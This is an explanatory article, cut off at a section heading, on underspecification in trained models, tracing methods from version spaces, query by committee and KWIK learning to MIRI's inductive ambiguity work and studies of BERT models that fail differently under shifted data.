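# Underspecification in Trained Models, and Methods That Train Several Hypotheses and Ask Which Was Meant

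## When training data fits more than one rule

A machine learning training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this definition and compared the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation. The labelled examples correspond to the equations. If several rules reproduce all the labels, training still returns a single model, and which rule it follows can depend on arbitrary details such as the random numbers at the start of the run.

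Engineers often discover the problem only after using a model on new kinds of input. Some researchers in machine learning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have responded by building systems that learn several rules from the same data, then prompt a person for the information needed to choose among them.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains its method with a simple example. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class, has to learn to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, so at least two rules fit: go by the animal, or go by the background. Later the classifier is given all four combinations of animal and background.

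| Photograph | Present in training? | Answer of the animal rule | Answer of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

Both rules score 100% in training. On a new set with equal numbers of the four combinations, they give different answers for the bottom two rows, which make up half of the photographs. If the designer wanted an animal classifier, the background rule scores 50% on the new set because it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, with L classes and a balanced test set, a model that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L on recognising another. With ten animals and ten backgrounds, the score would drop to 10%.

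One label can decide between the two rules. If a person is asked to label a photograph of a cow on sand, the answer "cow" eliminates the background rule and "camel" eliminates the animal rule. ("Camel" could be a reasonable answer, since the same photographs could be used to train a terrain classifier.) A label for another cow on grass would eliminate neither rule. A system that holds both rules can find useful photographs without any labels by looking for those on which the rules give different answers. If only one new photograph in ten has a mismatched animal and background, someone who picks photographs at random needs ten labels on average to reach the first informative one.

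A single label is enough here only because the list of candidates has two entries. Training fixes the answers in the top two rows of the table and leaves the bottom two open, so four rules fit. The two not listed are "camel only for a camel on sand, otherwise cow" and "cow only for a cow on grass, otherwise camel". If the person replies "cow" to the cow on sand, the animal rule still fits, but so does "camel only for a camel on sand", and separating those takes a label for a camel on grass. With three two-valued properties that always vary together in training, such as animal, background and time of day, 64 rules fit the data, and with five, more than a billion do. Any method that learns several rules therefore needs a way to decide which ones are worth telling apart.

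The animals come from earlier work. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that real recognition systems labelled cows correctly in a pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) then used cows and camels in a thought experiment.

### Terms for training, testing and shift

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, here photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Engineers normally keep part of the data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This *held-out test* detects whether a model has memorised its training photographs without learning a rule that works on new ones. The animal rule and the background rule both score 100% on this test, because the held-out photographs also show only cows on grass and camels on sand. *Shifted data* come from a different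 source, such as the balanced set with all four combinations.

The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training but is not what the designer meant. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, not on the pixels. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that a preference for colour or texture over shape is wrong for birds and cars but would be sensible for reading traffic signs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly defines a spurious correlation as one that holds in development but not in deployment. When the spurious feature predicts every training label, as the background does here, there is *complete correlation*, and the labels cannot separate the spurious feature from the intended one. A cow on sand is a *cross-type example*, an input on which the two features point to different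 labels. Scimeca and colleagues call such inputs "off-diagonal" because, in a grid of animals against backgrounds, the training photographs fill only the diagonal.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Training twice on the same data with different seeds can produce different rules. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier to blurred photographs five times, changing only the seed. The training objective reached nearly the same value each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

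Several models trained for the same task and used together form an *ensemble*. If one model relies on the animal and another on the background, they would disagree about a cow on sand, and an engineer could treat the disagreement as a warning. Ten models that all rely on the background would give the same wrong answer, so the engineer would get no warning. D'Amour and colleagues also caution that when some equally accurate models generalise badly, averaging the answers of all the models may not do better on shifted data than using one carefully chosen model.

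### The near-optimal set

The idea of "all the rules that fit" has a precise form. Let F be the class of models under consideration, for instance every setting of the weights of some network. Let P be the training distribution, and let R(f) be the risk of a model f, meaning its average loss on examples from P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. For a small threshold ε, Lee and colleagues define the *near-optimal set* as

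F_ε = { f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ ε }.

In the example, this set contains the animal rule, the background rule and the two mixed rules even when ε = 0, provided the class F can express them.

Many papers call it a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and they often measure the threshold from the best model's error instead of from zero. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) does this, and gives a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy as the typical tolerance. The choice matters when labels are noisy. If no model can get below 10% error, the set with an absolute threshold of 1% is empty, but the set within 1% of the best model is not. In the cows and camels example, the two sets are the same because the best error is zero. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes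 the full set from the "empirical" one, which contains only the near-optimal models that particular training procedures reach, so an animal classifier can belong to the full set even if no run ever returns it.

A held-out test from the same source cannot determine which model in the near-optimal set to choose. Take two models f and g from the set, with error rate as the risk. Wherever they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so the probability that they differ on an example from P is at most R(f) + R(g), which is at most 2ε. If ε is 1%, they differ on at most 2% of photographs from the training source, and if ε is zero, they differ on none. The bound applies only to P, so f and g can disagree on every photograph that P never produces. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the training distribution does not reliably indicate which model will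 do best on shifted data.

The difficulty arises even when the correlation is incomplete. Suppose one training photograph in a hundred is a cross-type example. The background rule then has an error rate of 1%, so it still belongs to the near-optimal set at ε = 1%. On a large enough held-out test, a perfect animal rule would score one percentage point higher, but a real animal model could easily lose that lead by making a few mistakes on blurred or crowded photographs.

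### When the best predictor needs the spurious feature

A model may rely on the background because of what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, rather than underspecification. In structural failure, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature.

This case arises in the example if the photographs are so blurred that the animal's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time, while the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The background is then right and the shape wrong in 19 photographs out of 100, and the reverse is true in 4. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two conflict, and scores 95%. The animal rule scores 80%, which is far from optimal, so a designer who wants it has to give up 15 points of accuracy on the training distribution.

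Arjovsky and colleagues work out a numerical version. A quantity X₁ influences an outcome Y, which equals X₁ plus random noise, and Y in turn influences X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. When the noise in Y has variance 10, the best linear prediction of Y from both quantities is

X₁/11 + 10·X₂/11.

Almost all the weight is on X₂, which is a consequence of the outcome, not a cause of it. Predicting from X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 10, and adding X₂ lowers it to about 0.9, so any procedure that minimises training error will rely on X₂. If something later breaks the link between Y and X₂, such as a faulty instrument that reports X₂ as a million whatever the outcome, the prediction will be off by roughly 900,000.

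D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the images do not show, so a classifier should use the ink to predict accurately on those images, but a new patient's skin would have no such marks.

When the photographs are sharp, shape alone identifies every animal, so a classifier that uses the intended rule loses no accuracy on the training distribution. That classifier is available, but nothing in training selects it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many perception tasks, the relevant features likewise contain enough information to recover the label almost with certainty. They conjecture that constraining the model further in such tasks need not reduce its accuracy on the training distribution, which makes underspecification the more hopeful diagnosis.

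Structural failure and underspecification are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Structural failure should produce the same defect in every training run, whereas underspecification can make runs with different seeds fail differently, and D'Amour and colleagues used such variation as evidence of underspecification. But runs that all fail alike may still have had a good alternative that none of them found. Scimeca and colleagues gave networks several equally predictive cues and found that the networks preferred them in much the same order across architectures and random starts, usually with colour first. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that ordinarily trained models can rely on the background even when shape fully determines the label and the background is only partly correlated with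 it.

### Why more of the same data does not help

More data from the training distribution doesn't fix either failure. In the structural case, the best predictor on that distribution is itself the problem, and more data only gives a more exact estimate of it. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the weights converge to 1/11 and 10/11 as the data grows. In the underspecified case, all four rules would still fit the data after a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand.

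D'Amour and colleagues show the same problem outside image recognition with a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. Yet under the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and about 36% at the peak of the second. More precise early counts would not distinguish the two forecasts, but counts from later weeks or a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

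A different kind of information would help. Teney and colleagues use "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired, and they argue that larger datasets and networks will not close it by themselves. Very large collections do often contain some cows on beaches, but they help because they are varied, and size is only a way of getting that variety. A designer who already suspects that the model relies on the background can photograph a cow on sand. It is harder to deal with correlations that nobody has noticed, when there are more candidate rules than anyone could write down. This raises the question of whether a system can find the other rules that fit its training data by itself, and then ask people which one they meant in few enough questions that they will answer.

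## 1977 to 2017: learners that ask when the data are ambiguous

Long before neural networks dominated machine learning, researchers wrote programs that keep several candidate rules and request labels to choose among them. They proved how many labels such programs need, but they assumed that the designer had supplied a list of candidates that included the right rule. In the 2010s, AI alignment researchers turned to this work for cases in which nobody can write such a list.

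### Version spaces

A *version space* is the set of all rules in some fixed class that agree with every training example so far. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method for finding this set, called candidate elimination, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Candidate elimination keeps all the rules that fit and deletes those that a new example contradicts, so it never has to backtrack as a program that commits to a single rule does when that rule fails. The version space is the near-optimal set with a threshold of zero, except that error is measured on the training examples and not on the source they came from.

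Suppose a program has to label photographs "cow" or "not cow", and it can choose only among rules that list the conditions a photograph must meet to count as "cow". The possible conditions are that the animal is a cow, the ground is grass, and the picture shows daylight. A rule can include or omit each one, which makes eight rules, from "no conditions" (everything is a cow) to the rule that requires all three. If the training photographs show only cows on grass in daylight, all labeled "cow", all eight rules fit. Adding a photograph of a cow on sand at night, also labeled "cow", eliminates every rule that requires grass or daylight. That leaves "no conditions" and "the animal is a cow", and a photograph of a camel labeled "not cow" eliminates "no conditions".

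Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and most general rules that still fit the data, because every rule between them also fits. At the start of the example, two rules represent all eight, and with 20 conditions they would represent more than a million.

Two labels were enough because the designer allowed only eight rules. If a rule could assign any label to any of the eight kinds of photograph, 128 rules would fit the data, and no example supports leaving out the other 120.

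### Query by committee

Some photographs separate the eight rules better than others. Four of the rules require daylight and four don't, so labeling a cow on grass at night eliminates four rules whether the label is "cow" or "not cow". A cow on sand in daylight likewise tests the grass requirement, and a camel on grass in daylight tests the cow requirement. Together, the three labels identify the rule. A camel on sand at night is a worse choice because only the "no conditions" rule classifies it as a cow.

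In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. If a fraction p of the version space gives one answer to an input and the rest gives the other, the label supplies on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the target. An even split gives one bit, the most a two-way label can supply. The camel on sand at night, with a split of one to seven, gives about 0.54.

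For most models, nobody can calculate how an input splits the version space. Seung and colleagues estimate the split with a committee, an even number of models drawn at random from the version space. They search for an input that half the members classify as positive and half as negative, obtain its label, draw a new committee that fits the enlarged training set, and repeat. Larger committees bring each query closer to halving the version space.

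Their first test case was a guessing game in which a teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and replies "higher" or "lower" to each guess. If the learner guesses at random, most guesses soon land in regions already excluded. After ten random guesses, the interval known to contain the number has an average length of 1/6. Ten guesses, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, reduce it to 1/1024.

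The second case was a perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and picks a class by the sign of the total. Its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they were random, and eventually fell exponentially when the committee chose them. But until there were about as many examples as weights, a committee of two did hardly better than random selection. Queries also became harder to find as the error fell, because the search time grows as the inverse of the error. At an error of one in a thousand, the committee has to screen on the order of a thousand unlabelled inputs to find one its members disagree on.

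In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved more generally that a two-member committee's error falls exponentially with the number of queries, as long as the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum. They showed that this result applies to a broader family of smooth functions with a cut-off.

The random draw matters in the cow and camel example because a committee drawn at random from the version space would probably include rules based on the animal and rules based on the background. Trained networks tend to share the same preferences, as Scimeca and colleagues found, so a committee of them might agree on a cow on sand and never request the label. Later neural methods deal with this by training the members to disagree. The procedure also needs a cow on sand among the unlabelled photographs.

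### Breiman's Rashomon effect

Candidate elimination and query by committee both assume that some rule in the class fits every example. Real data seldom meet this assumption, because measurements contain errors and some causes go unrecorded. The version space is then empty, but many models can still fit the data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, and the term "Rashomon set" for the set of near-optimal models comes from it.

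Breiman's simplest example is a linear equation that predicts an outcome from five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations that share almost no variables, so each implies that different variables matter. Removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data could also produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

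Breiman was mainly concerned with what statisticians conclude from their models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his argument that if many different models are equally good, a statistician cannot determine which of them generated the data. The 32 networks show that equally accurate solutions exist in ordinary practice, but Breiman did not test how far they would diverge on shifted data.

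Breiman suggested combining the competing models. On a database of toxic and nontoxic chemicals, averaging many small models was significantly more accurate than using a single small model. But when the models disagree about a cow on sand, averaging only gives the majority's answer, whereas query by committee would request a label.

### "Knows what it knows"

Query by committee reduces the number of labels a learner needs, but the learner can still give wrong answers while it is learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a stricter standard, called KWIK, under which a learner may decline to answer a limited number of times and every answer it gives must be accurate.

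They motivate it with an agent that has to find the lowest-cost of three paths through a network. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features, and the agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the path with the fewest steps, which costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 would explain every cost it has observed, and they predict a cost of 14 for each of the other paths. An agent that adopts those weights will never leave its first path, although another path costs only 12. A KWIK agent works out which costs follow from its observations. The path that costs 12 includes a step whose cost the observations don't determine, so the agent provisionally assumes that step costs zero, tries the path and finds that its total cost is lower. With d unknown weights and exact observations, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

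The formal version is a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a class of rules H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The adversary picks the true rule h* from H and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input x, the learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, for "I don't know". The learner fails if any answer differs from h*(x) by more than ε, and the probability of failure over the whole run must not exceed δ. After each ⊥, the learner observes the label, which may be noisy. The number of ⊥s must stay below a bound that depends on ε, δ and H.

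A KWIK guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. This matters because a system in use often influences its own inputs. A spam filter, for instance, changes what spammers write. Results that assume a fixed source of examples don't cover such inputs.

#### The enumeration algorithm with eight rules

When H is finite and labels contain no errors, Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm meets the standard. It keeps the version space and compares the answers of all the rules in it on each new input. If the rules agree, it gives their answer. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, receives the label and deletes every rule the label contradicts.

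Take the eight rules about cows, grass and daylight, and suppose the true rule demands all three conditions. The photographs could arrive in this order:

| Photograph | The one surviving rule that answers "cow" | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand at night | No conditions | Not cow | 7 |
| Cow on sand at night | Cow | Not cow | 6 |
| Camel on grass at night | Grass | Not cow | 5 |
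| Camel on sand in daylight | Daylight | Not cow | 4 |
| Cow on grass at night | Cow and grass | Not cow | 3 |
| Cow on sand in daylight | Cow and daylight | Not cow | 2 |
| Camel on grass in daylight | Grass and daylight | Not cow | 1 |

The algorithm outputs ⊥ seven times, which is the most that any order of photographs can produce. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two surviving rules disagree, and the label then eliminates at least one of them. Once a single rule is left, no disagreement is possible, so the limit is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of rules. The algorithm also never gives a wrong answer. No label contradicts the true rule, so it always survives, and when all the survivors agree, they agree with it.

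Three well-chosen photographs identified the same rule earlier. The extra four labels are the price of taking inputs in whatever order they come.

#### When the list is vast

With 20 conditions instead of three, the same construction gives 1,048,576 rules and can force the learner to make 1,048,575 requests. A person answering one a minute, day and night, would need about two years. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can instead answer "not cow" whenever the rules disagree. Each mistake then shows that at least one condition is unnecessary, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. For a slightly larger class of rules on n yes-or-no variables, Li and colleagues report that a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of labels that grows like 2^(n/2).

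Allowing a system one mistake can greatly reduce the number of labels it must request. Suppose it has 10,000 candidate rules with yes-or-no answers and sees the correct label after every guess. It asks for a label before guessing only if more than 100 rules support each answer, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each request eliminates more than 100 rules, so it makes at most 99 requests this way. If a majority guess is wrong, at most 100 rules remain. The system then asks whenever the remaining rules disagree, which adds at most 99 requests. The maximum is therefore 198 requests, compared with 9,999 if no mistakes are allowed. This is useful for sorting photographs, but not for tasks where one mistake could be catastrophic.

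A more structured class can also be manageable. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible guest lists, but only 380 ways to pick the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 379 labels are enough.

A learner needs more labels when some may be wrong, because one label can no longer eliminate a rule. The simplest noisy problem is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, for which Li and colleagues' bound is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 tosses. The same calculation applies when people disagree about a photograph and a system has to estimate the share who would call it a cow.

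#### When the true rule is missing

The proof that the algorithm never errs assumes that the true rule is in H, which is called *realizability*. Suppose the designer wants only living cows, but no rule in H distinguishes a cow from a plastic model. After a few labels, the only rule left may be "the animal is a cow". The algorithm will then label the plastic cow outside a butcher's shop "cow" without making a request, because no other rule is left to disagree. It still makes at most |H| − 1 requests, but its answers can be wrong.

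Li and colleagues note that the algorithm can detect a missing rule if the version space becomes empty. This never happens with only two possible labels, because the algorithm requests a label only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them matches whichever label it receives. If a list of yes-or-no rules omits the true one, the algorithm therefore makes confident errors without detecting the omission. Li and colleagues left open the case in which the true rule lies outside the class.

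### Learning values and asking the wrong questions

Alignment researchers applied these ideas to labels that express what people want. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a powerful system that learns from rated examples which outcomes are valuable. Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

Suppose the examples include happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. The ratings fit the rule that happy people are valuable and the rule that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable equally well. A system that follows the second rule might fill the world with animatronic figures. A designer could prevent this by including such figures with a low rating, but may never think to do so. Soares concludes that a safe system must itself identify the dimensions along which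 its training data do not vary and ask its operators about them.

There are many such dimensions. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. If each of n conditions might or might not matter, the version space contains 2ⁿ rules, and even perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can take n answers to identify the right one. A system with 5,000 untested conditions needs some idea of which ones people are likely to care about, or it has to ask about them all.

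The paper suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, citing Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011). A child who sees three different kinds of horse and hears the word "horse" each time does not take it to mean "animal". If animals were ten times as numerous as horses, three animals picked at random would all be horses only one time in a thousand, so the narrower meaning explains the examples far better. This reasoning helps only when the possible meanings cover different cases. If the world contained no animatronic figures when the designer collected the ratings, "happy people" and "human-shaped things proclaiming happiness" covered the same cases, so the examples favour neither.

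Soares also suggests that a system with a detailed model of people might already have the information needed to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would then be designing the system to use that information correctly.

### The tank story

Soares illustrates the problem with a well-known story about a classifier meant to find tanks hidden among trees. It performed very well, even on photographs held out from training, but failed on new ones. All the photographs of empty woods came from a sunny day and all those with tanks from a cloudy day, so the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

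The story is probably a legend. *Detecting Tanks*, an online investigation of its origins, points out that the 1992 paper by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, which Soares cites, calls the story a legend and gives no source. The details also vary, with some versions putting the tanks in sunshine and others having the classifier distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The story may have begun with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting from the audience at a conference that a tank-detecting network had only learned to recognise sunny days. Researchers have since reproduced the failure with real images, so the lesson no longer depends on the story being true.

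A person looking at those photographs could see that they might be meant to show tanks or sunny weather, and could ask which. Alignment researchers argued that query methods normally work differently. Brightness is a very simple feature, so a classifier would probably learn it first. If it then looked for uncertain cases, it might generate meaningless patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness and ask the user whether they are tanks. The user, not understanding the questions, would answer "no" every time. The system would learn a more exact brightness threshold but still have no concept of a tank.

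In the high-low game, suppose every rule the learner considers is a threshold on brightness. Query by committee can then locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the scale using ten ideal queries. But if the intended rule depends on something other than brightness, those queries don't help, because they only refine the brightness rule and the learner needs to find another plausible rule.

The two kinds of query are the same when the hypothesis class already contains both ideas. A committee with one rule for tanks and one for brightness would disagree about a photograph of a tank in sunshine, which a person can understand. The argument therefore doesn't refute query by committee, but it does mean that the method depends on how the rules are produced.

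### The first of eight research topics

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight research topics for MIRI in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The first, *inductive ambiguity identification*, aimed to train systems that detect when the training data leave the classification of a new case largely open, and that consult a person only when necessary. The term came from an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014).

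They add an example that is better sourced than the tank story. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His colleagues had prepared the slides for each type on a different day, and the classifier had learned to identify the types by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

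Taylor and colleagues looked for existing methods that might solve the problem, but each made an assumption they could not accept. A Bayesian classifier assigns probabilities to its possible parameters, so it can become uncertain about a tank in unusual light, but only if the designer has included a variable for whether light is relevant. Ordinary neural networks are often highly confident about inputs unlike any in their training data. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one, say, 95% of the time, but the guarantee holds only if new cases are statistically similar to the old ones. Even then, it allows about 500 misses in 10,000 cases, and a single error could be unacceptable in the settings Taylor and colleagues had in mind.

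KWIK came closest, since it permits no errors and can handle changing inputs, such as when an army disguises its tanks after learning about the classifier. But efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as short lists and linear rules with few variables, and the true rule had to be in the class. An "agnostic" version by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) partly relaxes that requirement, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

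Neural networks fall well outside the hypothesis classes these guarantees cover. Taylor and colleagues therefore presented the topic as a set of open problems: extending KWIK to richer classes, finding weaker assumptions that still give a guarantee, and flagging patterns that none of the system's hypotheses can model well.

### A prior with a grain of truth

Taylor described one attempt to weaken realizability in a talk that appeared in 2017 as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The system starts with a prior Q, which gives a probability to every rule f that maps inputs to labels. Q is wrong in some way, and there is an unknown "true" prior P. The aim is to classify almost as well, on average over P, as a system that knew P from the start. If Q could be wrong in any way at all, there would be little to guarantee, so Taylor adds a "grain of truth" assumption:

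Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

Q is a mixture in which P has a weight of 1/k, so with k = 10, a rule with a probability of 50% under P must have at least 5% under Q. The system has not determined which component of the mixture is right.

In the talk, Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a system can do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as supervised learning from examples that arrive one at a time. The talk does not include a complete algorithm or a theorem.

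A simple procedure, which is not from the talk, shows how the assumption can be used. Summing the inequality over any set of rules gives a bound on the set's probability under P, which is at most k times its probability under Q. The system can therefore discard the least probable rules under Q, with a total probability under Q of at most δ/k, and run enumeration on the rest. Under P, the true rule is among the discarded rules with probability at most δ, so if the labels are error-free, the system gives no wrong answers during the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

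Suppose Q gives the first rule a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. With k = 10 and δ = 1%, the system has to keep ten rules and makes at most nine requests. If the prior is much worse, with k = 1,000, it has to keep 17 rules and makes at most 16 requests. So a prior that favours a few rules can be badly wrong without adding many requests. Spreading the prior evenly over a million rules hardly helps, because leaving out 0.1% of the probability still leaves 999,000 rules.

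The assumption is weaker than requiring the correct prior, but every rule with nonzero probability under P must still have nonzero probability under Q. If Q gives the living-cow rule zero probability, no value of k satisfies the assumption. A designer also can't measure k directly, because P is unknown.

### Five tests for a solution

These texts suggest five tests for a system that is supposed to notice when its training could mean more than one thing:

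1. It finds the alternative rules without a person naming them.
2. The rule the designer intended is among them.
3. Its questions concern ideas that a person can recognise.
4. It asks few enough questions that people will answer them.
5. It notices the ambiguity before it acts on the wrong rule.

A learner that enumerates hypotheses can ask which one was meant before it makes a mistake, but only because the designer has already listed the alternatives and included the intended rule. In Soares's example of the animatronic figures, the designer might have done neither. An experimenter who knows the intended rule can test whether any of the learner's hypotheses follows it on shifted data. Outside an experiment, the rule could be missing without anyone knowing.

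A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to contain the intended rule, but it also requires more questions, up to |H| − 1 in the worst case. A system can escape this trade-off only if it has some information about which differences matter to people, which would also help it avoid questions about grey pixels. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant of active learning in which people supply counterexamples to the system's current hypothesis. This makes learning exponentially faster in some cases, but they caution that people may need hypotheses that are easier to understand before they can do it efficiently for complex systems.

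Methods that compare their hypotheses on a large collection of new, unlabelled inputs also need someone to gather that collection first. A system already in use may have to classify its first photograph of a cow on sand before a second one arrives. Enumeration can output ⊥ on that first photograph if the rules on its list give it different labels.

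## 2019 to 2022: equally accurate networks that fail differently

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how differently equally accurate networks behave on shifted data, which Breiman had not tested. They used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. Engineers can adapt, or fine-tune, such a model to a specific task with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

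### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

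On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. Since each model was wrong about 16% of the time, two models could have differed on up to 32% of the sentence pairs, but they differed on only about 7%.

Sentence pairs labeled "entailment" in MNLI tend to share many words, so a model can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although the first doesn't entail the second. HANS, a test set that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick, contains many such pairs. A model that relies on shared words gets all of them wrong, while random guessing would score 50%.

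| Sentence type | Example in which the first sentence does not imply the second | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
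| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five types, the worst model scored 5% and the best 55%. On HANS pairs where the shared-words shortcut gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%.

MNLI contains a few exceptions to the correlation between shared words and entailment. In one pair that all 100 models got wrong, the second sentence swaps the names of two animals. A model that ignores these exceptions loses little accuracy.

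McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally easy to reach, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine where a run ends. Later work on the same 100 models supports the idea that runs reach distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. This grouping almost exactly separated the models that did relatively well on the shared-words sentences from those that failed.

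### Predictive multiplicity

Models with nearly the same accuracy can also give conflicting predictions for the same case in ordinary test data, which Marx and colleagues (2019) called predictive multiplicity. This matters most when the cases are people, because the decision about someone may then depend on which model a company happened to keep.

Two BERT models conflict on only 7% of the MNLI pairs, but such conflicts add up quickly across all 100 models. Every model labelled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On the other 2,763 pairs, 28% of the total, some models were right and others wrong. If the pairs were loan applications, the seed could change the outcome for more than a quarter of the applicants.

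### A test for underspecification

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, a group of 40 researchers mostly at Google, turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score about the same on held-out data, so that they all belong to the near-optimal set.
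3. Run *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. A stress test can score subgroups separately, use shifted data, or change one detail of an input and compare the answers.
4. Examine how the models' results vary on the stress tests.

They count the variation as evidence of underspecification only if it passes three checks. First, it should be large compared with the variation on the ordinary test. Second, it should be hard to predict from ordinary accuracy, because if the models with slightly higher test scores also did best on the stress test, an engineer could pick the top scorer. They measure this predictability with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Third, the differences should be systematic, meaning larger than chance would produce on a finite test set.

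#### How a starting value determines an epidemic forecast

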